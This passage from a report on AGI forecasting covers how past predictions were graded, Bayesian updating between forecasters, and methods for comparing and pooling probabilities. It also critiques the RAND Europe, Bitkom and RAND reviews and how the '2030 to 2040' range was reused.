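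The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which mostly kept to schedule, so averaging all 15 gives 0.75. They prefer to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own. That is reasonable, but they chose this method after seeing the results. They also found a mistake in a graph they had published with the scenario. AI's time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on the faulty graph, and at 1.04 times the pace their model should have shown.

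Dividing the scenario's intervals by the estimated pace gives new dates for its events. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those intervals stretch to 32 and 51 months, which moves the events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimated pace to about 0.75, which gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same and that the events would happen at all. Benchmarks from 2025 can't test whether automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year.

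Heads of AI companies have made bolder claims with less detail. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks well-known predictions, marks three of them as missed:

- Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Amodei's claim came true about a year late if it referred only to his own company, where Claude now writes more than 90% of merged code. Even that is hard to date, because Observer (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as putting the share at "pretty much 100%" in January, ten months before the company reported 90%. Whether Altman's forecast missed is debatable, since Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, and some people would call that joining the workforce. Musk's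 claim is wrong.

The website also marks Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists as a miss, because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton had said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but the site graded whether it had replaced them.

Todd judges the company heads less harshly. He says that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is compatible with the list of misses, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss when forecasts are scored yes or no. His rule isn't much help with AGI, however, because it turns the "one to four years" that some laboratory leaders expect into a range of one to 12 years.

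Observer reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to 12 months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish. The 12 months end in January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that take people two hours or longer, so his forecast will probably be wrong.

### How to grade "AGI 2027"

The annual *State of AI Report*, led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the next 12 months, which its authors grade a year later. State of AI Report (2026) gives its results since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The 2025 predictions had the lowest share of full hits, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

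Few forecasters publish their failures so openly, but the authors grade their own predictions. They also don't attach probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration or tell how hard the predictions were. Many of the missed predictions came true, but later than predicted. In 2023, for example, the authors predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and it took longer.

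Some verdicts depend heavily on the grader. The authors counted the forecast "A Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard" as a hit because one Chinese model topped a web development ranking. They acknowledge that this wasn't general supremacy, and a stricter grader could have called it a partial hit.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes nine predictions. Eight describe events, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. The ninth is only "AGI 2027." Its authors require each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one has only the deadline.

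In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the Korean commentator Jason Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade the AGI 2027 forecast, and contrasts it with LEAP's, which includes a definition. As with GPT-6 Astra, the answer will depend on the definition. An AI that passes Metaculus's tests for a weakly general system could count as a hit but still fall short of the LEAP or AI Impacts definition. The next report is also likely to appear in the autumn, before the forecast's deadline at the end of 2027. Publishing a definition and a grading date now could fix both problems.

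Checking a forecast part by part helps only a little. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that also expected AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall behind. A reader still has to decide how much that error matters to the date of AGI.

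Even careful forecasters can word a prediction in a way that makes it hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its writer's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed wrong after AI produced proofs that summer, but a closer look at its wording made the result less clear.

### From one milestone to a date in the 2040s

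Bayes' rule gives how much a single event should shift our confidence from one forecaster's view to another's. If Yusuf gave a milestone a 40% chance and Zoe gave it 5%, and it happens, the odds favoring Yusuf's view over Zoe's should rise eightfold, because 40% is eight times 5%.

new odds = old odds × (40% / 5%) = old odds × 8

If a planner trusted Yusuf and Zoe equally beforehand, the odds are now eight to one (a probability of 89%) that Yusuf has the better picture of AI. If she had trusted Zoe four times as much, the odds would go from four to one against Yusuf to two to one in his favour. Had the milestone not happened, the odds would have moved towards Zoe by a factor of only about 1.6 (95/60), because the absence of an unlikely event is much weaker evidence than its occurrence.

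Suppose Yusuf gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2045 and Zoe gives it 20%. A planner weights each forecast by how much she trusts the person who made it.

| | Trust in Yusuf | Planner's chance of AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 50% | 45% |
| The milestone happens | 89% | 64% |
| The milestone doesn't happen | 39% | 39% |

The jump to 64% is justified only if Yusuf's reason for expecting the milestone is also his reason for expecting AGI. Perhaps he thought that neural networks would keep getting better at reasoning, while Zoe thought they had reached their limit. If so, reaching the milestone is evidence against the belief that led Zoe to forecast a late date for AGI.

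Other disagreements have no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Some of the people who underestimated Cybench scores, for example, wrongly thought that companies would avoid publishing evidence that their models could hack. Forecasters can also agree on how likely a milestone is but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ mainly on how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If both had given a benchmark result an 80% chance, seeing that result would not favour either one's forecast of AGI.

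So far, there is little evidence that near-term accuracy identifies better long-term forecasters. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. Both tests cover short periods, and the tournament's concerns catastrophe rather than arrival dates. Still, planners can't currently use forecasters' accuracy on last year's benchmarks to choose between arrival dates of 2032 and 2055.

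She also has to avoid counting the same surprise several times. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' for the four AI results in the tournament gives factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying these gives odds of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. Multiplying is valid only if the results were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved. The factor of 3.7 from the Olympiad result alone is probably more accurate.

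When nearly all forecasters make the same error, that may be a reason to move all their AGI dates, but it doesn't show how far to move them. For example, if Abena expected in 2022 that a milestone would come in 2030 and AGI in 2045, and the milestone came in 2026, she would still have to decide how far to move her AGI date, if at all.

| How Abena explains the error | Her new date for AGI |
|---|---|
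| AI was four years further along than she thought, but is improving at the speed she expected | 2041 |
| AI is improving twice as fast as she expected | 2033 |
| The milestone turned out to be easy, and the obstacles to AGI are different ones | 2045 |

All three explanations fit, but a later milestone could help distinguish them. Suppose she had expected another milestone in 2036. If it arrived in 2029, that would suggest AI is improving twice as fast as she expected. If it arrived in 2032, that would suggest AI had only started further ahead than she thought. The third explanation is strongest for definitions of AGI that include physical work, because Olympiad gold is poor evidence of the ability to do such work.

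It helps to decide before an event what it would show, because people then can't easily say afterwards that it never mattered. In the follow-up study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute had both sides look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their minds most.

Scored 20-year forecasts would be better evidence, but hardly any exist. NISTEP's reviewers never compared predicted years with actual ones, and the British defence ministry's 2014 claims about machines in 2045 can't be checked for another 19 years. The next useful test comes in 2030, when the tournament's next batch of questions falls due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the odds shift ninefold towards the experts,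 but otherwise they shift towards the superforecasters by only 99/91, or about 1.09, which is too little to decide between the two groups.

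## Comparing and combining forecasts that disagree

The forecasts so far include median dates of 2030, 2042, 2050 and 2098. Averaging those years gives 2055, which matches none of them. A planner can do better by working out the probability each forecast implies that AGI will arrive by one fixed date, because probabilities for the same date are easier to compare than medians.

### Putting the forecasts on one scale

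Take the end of 2045. Some forecasters gave probabilities for dates on either side of it, and a straight line between the two gives a reasonable estimate. LEAP's experts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and 2045 is six of the eleven years along:

20% + (6/11) × 20% = 31%

A median date alone gives only a bound on the probability of an event by 2045. A group that gives the event a 50% chance by 2042 must give it more than 50% by 2045, but that could mean 52% or 90%.

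Two older sources belong in the comparison. Sarma and colleagues put the Samotsvety team's median at about 2043. Negele and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Epoch AI pooled forecasts of transformative AI, which Ajeya Cotra also tried to date, keeping mathematical models separate from human judgements.

| Forecaster | Event | Collected | Assumes | Chance by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
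| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | No major disruption to science | Over 50% (bound) |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | – | Under 50% (bound) |
| LEAP experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | – | About 31% (straight line) |
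| LEAP superforecasters | Same as above | April–May 2026 | – | Under 40% (bound) |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: one system passes four set tests | October 2026 | – | Over 75% (bound) |
| Metaculus | First general AI: harder tests, including building a model car | October 2026 | – | Over 50% (bound) |
| AI Futures forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Over 50% (bound) |
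| Samotsvety | AI passes a Turing test against a very able person with expert help | January 2023 | – | Over 50% (bound) |
| Epoch's pool of models | Transformative AI | By 2023 | – | About 22% (straight line) |
| Epoch's pool of judgements | Transformative AI | By 2023 | – | About 49% (straight line) |
| RAND Europe | AI matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | July–November 2025 | – | Cannot convert |
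| UK government scenarios | Human-level AI across most cognitive tasks | June 2026 | – | Cannot convert |
| Cybernews poll | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | October 2026 | – | Cannot convert |

The last three rows have no number because RAND Europe and the British scenario writers gave no probabilities, and the Cybernews percentages are shares of people.

### The dates that company heads give

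The heads of AI companies are listed in a separate table because they mostly give dates without probabilities and have money at stake. Musk's date comes from a list in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, and Amodei's comes from Sarma and colleagues. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports the most recent forecast from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

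| Who | Latest date | What he expects | His interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | End of 2026 | AGI, with no definition given | Runs xAI, which needs investors |
| Dario Amodei | 2027, or January 2028 at the latest | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and wants the industry to slow down |
| Demis Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Runs Google's AI laboratory and wants governments to take AGI seriously |

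In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, which puts the middle of his range in 2033. By October 2026 the middle had moved to 2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size of the change is uncertain.

He has at least proposed a test, in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is a poor match for the other definitions, since an AI could do every office job in Europe and still fail it.

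Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. This makes his dates harder to use. A warning can be worth giving even if the event has only a 20% chance of happening, so a planner can't tell from the warning how likely he thinks the event is.

Company spending doesn't independently confirm these dates either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most are often the ones predicting AGI soonest, and that a firm might spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival. Sceptics can have interests too. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and was promoting a rival design to language models when he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

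### Finding out why two forecasts differ

Suppose Tariq gives AGI a 70% chance by 2045 and Ulla gives it 20%. A planner calls them both and learns that Ulla's definition of AGI included plumbing and nursing. When the planner asks only about desk work, she says 35%. Her forecast also dated from 2023, and after a week with the newest systems she raises it to 45%. The gap between the two forecasts has halved to 25 percentage points without either forecaster having to persuade the other.

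The planner then asks both about a milestone that might explain the rest.

| | Tariq | Ulla |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| AGI by 2045 if it does | 90% | 90% |
| AGI by 2045 if it doesn't | 40% | 40% |
| **AGI by 2045** | **70%** | **45%** |

Tariq's total is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%, and Ulla's is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40%, or 45%. They disagree only about how likely AI is to take over AI research by 2030. The planner now knows to watch for that, and can expect the two to agree by 2031.

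Published forecasts rarely separate this neatly, but there is some evidence on each cause.

Forecasts can disagree because they are about different events. The latest AI Impacts dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation are 56 years apart. People also don't always notice what an event includes. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher in 2023 gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. HLMI includes that job, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first.

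Forecasts made on different dates aren't directly comparable, because an older one leaves out recent news and still assigns some probability to years that have passed. Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2043, which extends to roughly 53% by 2045. Suppose 10 of those 53 points fell before the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance by 2045 becomes (53 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 48%. This correction lowers the probability, but the news since 2023 would probably have led Samotsvety to raise it, so making only one of the two adjustments would be misleading.

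Forecasts can disagree because they come from different respondents. The groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave medians up to ten years apart on the same question. The effect of who was surveyed is harder to measure across separate surveys, because their questions usually differ too.

**Real disputes.** Sarma and colleagues sort what remains into three questions.

- *Feedback.* Will AI that helps with AI research make progress much faster? Some researchers expect years of progress within months. Others think that more than a decade could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because hardware, data or new ideas would hold it back. A rising share of research done by AI wouldn't settle the matter, because companies may need it just to keep up the present pace.
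- *Reliability.* Will today's methods, with more data and computing power, cope with unfamiliar problems that take many steps? People who think so tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s. Those who think that current methods need new ideas expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s, or after 2050 if the obstacles are deeper. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how models trained for $10 billion or more handle new kinds of task.
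- *Adoption.* How long will firms take to change how they work? American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory, so the comparison flatters AI.

A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is forecasting an invention and the other its consequences. If a planner averaged their dates, the result would not be a meaningful forecast of either event.

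### Combining two probabilities

Sometimes forecasters still disagree after this work. Say two of them consider the same event on the same day, and one gives it a 10% chance and the other 60%. The simplest way to combine the two forecasts is to average them, which gives 35%.

The other common method works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 for the first forecaster and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for the second. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

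√(0.11 × 1.5) = 0.41

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.41 / 1.41, or 29%. This is lower than the average because moving from 10% to 5% cuts the odds by more than half.

The average is the right choice for a planner who thinks one forecaster is right about AI but can't tell which. If 10% and 60% are equally likely to be the correct probability, the overall probability is 35%. This approach fits disputes such as whether today's methods can ever lead to AGI, where a compromise wouldn't describe either side's view.

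The geometric mean makes more sense when both forecasters have roughly the same picture but each has weighed the evidence a little wrongly. It also gives the same result whether the planner pools the forecasts before or after news arrives. Suppose both forecasters see a result that triples their odds, raising their probabilities to 25% and 82%. The geometric mean of their odds also triples. With the average, the order matters. Averaging the new probabilities gives 53%, but tripling the odds of the old 35% average gives 62%. To get the same result either way, the planner would have to give more weight to the forecaster who had thought the news more likely.

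One extreme answer can distort a geometric mean. If the first forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would have fallen from 35% to 30%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 29% to under 4%. Samotsvety removes extreme answers before taking the geometric mean of the odds, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Giving more weight to people with better records has improved short-term forecasts, but nobody has established how to do it for events decades away.

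None of these methods works when the forecasters had different events in mind. If the 10% is for machines that can do every job and the 60% is for a system that passes four tests, their average of 35% doesn't estimate the probability of either event. A planner who trusts both forecasters can still use each figure to set a wide limit on the probability of the other event. Any AI that can do every job could presumably pass the tests, so the chance of full automation is at most 60% and the chance of a system that passes the tests is at least 10%.

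Combining forecasts can also count the same opinion twice. Epoch's pool of judgements and the 80,000 Hours review both include Metaculus, Samotsvety and an AI Impacts survey, though the review uses a later survey. Anyone who averaged the two as separate sources would be combining opinions that mostly came from the same places.

A decision often requires less precision than this. Suppose a city planning an office district has worked out that it should build less if there is more than a 25% chance that AI will be able to do almost any desk job by 2045. LEAP's event is the closest match. Its experts' forecasts imply a 31% chance by 2045. Its superforecasters' forecasts imply 40% by 2047, or about 36% by 2045 if their curve rises as fast as the experts'. Either method of pooling the two groups gives between 33% and 34%, so all of these estimates for 2045 are above the city's threshold.

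Epoch's pool of models is below the threshold at 22%, but it is over three years old and concerns a different event. LEAP's panel has tended to underestimate recent progress, so correcting for this would probably raise its figure. The city should build less whether the true probability is 33% or 50%.

### RAND's review of the field

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field of AGI forecasting in 2026. They compared expert surveys, prediction platforms, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends, and treated company investment as an indirect signal. They would rather have decision-makers understand the theories behind the forecasts than average the dates.

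Some of the models they describe make very different assumptions from those based on the brain. Epoch's "Direct Approach" estimates the computation needed from the way language models improve with scale, and gives a median of about 2033. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson ignores how AI works and looks only at how long people have tried to build it. It starts from Laplace's rule for events that have never happened. After *n* failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* is:

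m / (n + m + 1)

Counting each year since the field's founding workshop in 1956 as one attempt gives 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of success in the 19 years to the end of 2045 is then 19 / 90, or 21%. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Davidson also tried counting growth in computation instead of years. Companies now add computation so quickly that many "attempts" fall in the near future, and some versions of the model then put AGI in the 2030s. The method is crude, but it is a useful check on people immersed in the latest results.

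Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust each kind of evidence is, meaning how consistent and independent it is. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the general movement towards earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects.

The high rating for the movement towards earlier dates looks too generous. Sarma and colleagues say that several independent methods agree on it, but also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistake. Survey respondents and Metaculus users were reacting to many of the same new models, so their agreement is good evidence that opinion has changed but weaker evidence that the earlier dates are right.

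The gaps they find are more convincing. Nobody has scored a forecast of AGI itself, and independent researchers haven't systematically reproduced the best-known models. Tests of AI can go out of date within months, and some have awkward ties to the companies whose models they test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a score.

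Forecasts can also change what they predict, as Japan's first survey may have done with the fax machine. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the chip industry planned around. A forecast date for AGI could similarly attract investment, or lead to regulation that delays AGI.

Sarma and colleagues propose several remedies:

- teams whose job is to find faults in the leading models
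- forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away
- permanent organisations outside the laboratories that keep writing new tests
- better models of how AI spreads through an economy
- standard measures of how much AI research AI is doing, which laboratories could share with regulators
- forecasts that depend on a decision, such as how the date would change under a different policy

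The last would help planners soonest, because a panel could add such questions to its next survey. The others need years of work, and the researchers admit that most of their agenda wouldn't matter if AGI arrived on the shortest timelines. They argue for doing it anyway because building an unnecessary forecasting system would be a much smaller mistake than being unprepared.

### How "2030 to 2040" was reached and reused

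RAND Europe's range is among the most convenient for a policymaker to quote. Negele and colleagues arrived at it in three steps.

1. They gathered existing forecasts, relying mainly on the 80,000 Hours review and Epoch's two pools.
2. They looked for a shortage that would stop progress. The computation used to train leading models was growing fivefold a year, while better algorithms halved the amount needed every eight months. Together these multiply effective computation by 5 × 2^(12/8), or about 14, each year. They found that electricity and money could slow this growth, but they found nothing that made AGI implausible.
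3. They judged that, "on balance", AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a "non-trivial chance" of it coming sooner.

No calculation connects the first two steps to the third. The Metaculus median they cite, then 2031, falls inside the range. The median they cite for AI researchers is in the 2040s, and those for Epoch's judgement and model pools are in the mid-2040s and the 2080s. Linear interpolation between Epoch's published figures gives a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2040 for the judgement pool and 18% for the model pool. The range therefore covers less than half of the probability in either pool, even with "or earlier" included.

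Negele and colleagues could fairly reply that they claim only that early AGI deserves attention, and that an 18% chance is enough to justify this. Opinion had also shifted toward earlier dates since Epoch's review. But readers can easily take "plausibly between 2030 and 2040" to mean "probably between 2030 and 2040".

Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*, a 2026 paper from Germany's digital industry association, also finds AGI plausible "between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier", and quotes RAND Europe in support. But it defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", while RAND Europe's definition requires only "most" economically useful work. An AI that could do 70% of that work would meet RAND Europe's definition but not Bitkom's.

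Bitkom calls RAND Europe's definition "no less ambitious", which is hard to reconcile with the difference between "most" and "almost all". A harder event should have a later range or a lower probability, unless new evidence offsets the difference. Bitkom does cite new evidence, including a July 2026 Metaculus median of early 2033 and METR's faster doubling time, so its reading of the evidence is partly its own. It also uses the range to argue for simpler rules on data centres and more venture capital, which would benefit many of its members.

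Sarma and colleagues also cite RAND Europe's range, calling it an "independent" assessment that reviewed "the same evidence". Only RAND Europe and Bitkom present the range as their own conclusion, and Bitkom had read RAND Europe's first, so finding the range in all three publications does not mean that three groups reached it separately.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes several paths to 2030 instead of choosing a year for AGI. In these paths, progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up sharply. The UN, the EU, the OECD and the governments of 30 countries nominated experts for the project, and such a varied group would struggle to agree on a date. A date might also have soon become outdated. The first edition, from January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year because AI was improving faster than an annual report could follow. Describing several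 paths is more honest than inventing agreement, but without probabilities, planners have the same problem as they do with the British scenarios.

### Questions to put to a new forecast

A planner can examine any new date with the same few questions. RAND Europe's answers are mixed.

| Question | RAND Europe's forecast |
|---|---|
| What has to happen, and who decides whether it has? | AI has to match people at "most economically useful cognitive work". Nobody has said how to measure "most" or who would judge. |
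| How likely is it, and by when? | It is "plausible" between 2030 and 2040. There is no probability. |
| How old is the evidence? | The search ended in November 2025, and Epoch's pools date from 2023. |
| What does it take for granted? | The check on computing power assumes no strong policy restrictions and no major fall in investment. |
| Who made it, and what do they gain? | Eleven researchers, mostly at universities and policy institutes. They have no AI model to sell, but they do recommend another report on AGI. |
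| Which other forecasts does it reuse? | Metaculus, Samotsvety and the AI Impacts surveys, each of which reached the authors through more than one review. |
| What would change it? | The authors name no result that would move the range. |

The forecast identifies its makers well but handles probability badly, which is what a planner most needs to know. A sentence like this one, with an invented figure, would fix much of the problem: "We think there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2040 AI will be able to do tasks that make up more than half of paid desk work in the EU, measured by hours, as judged by a named panel." People could disagree with that forecast, pool it with others of the same event, and check it in 2041.
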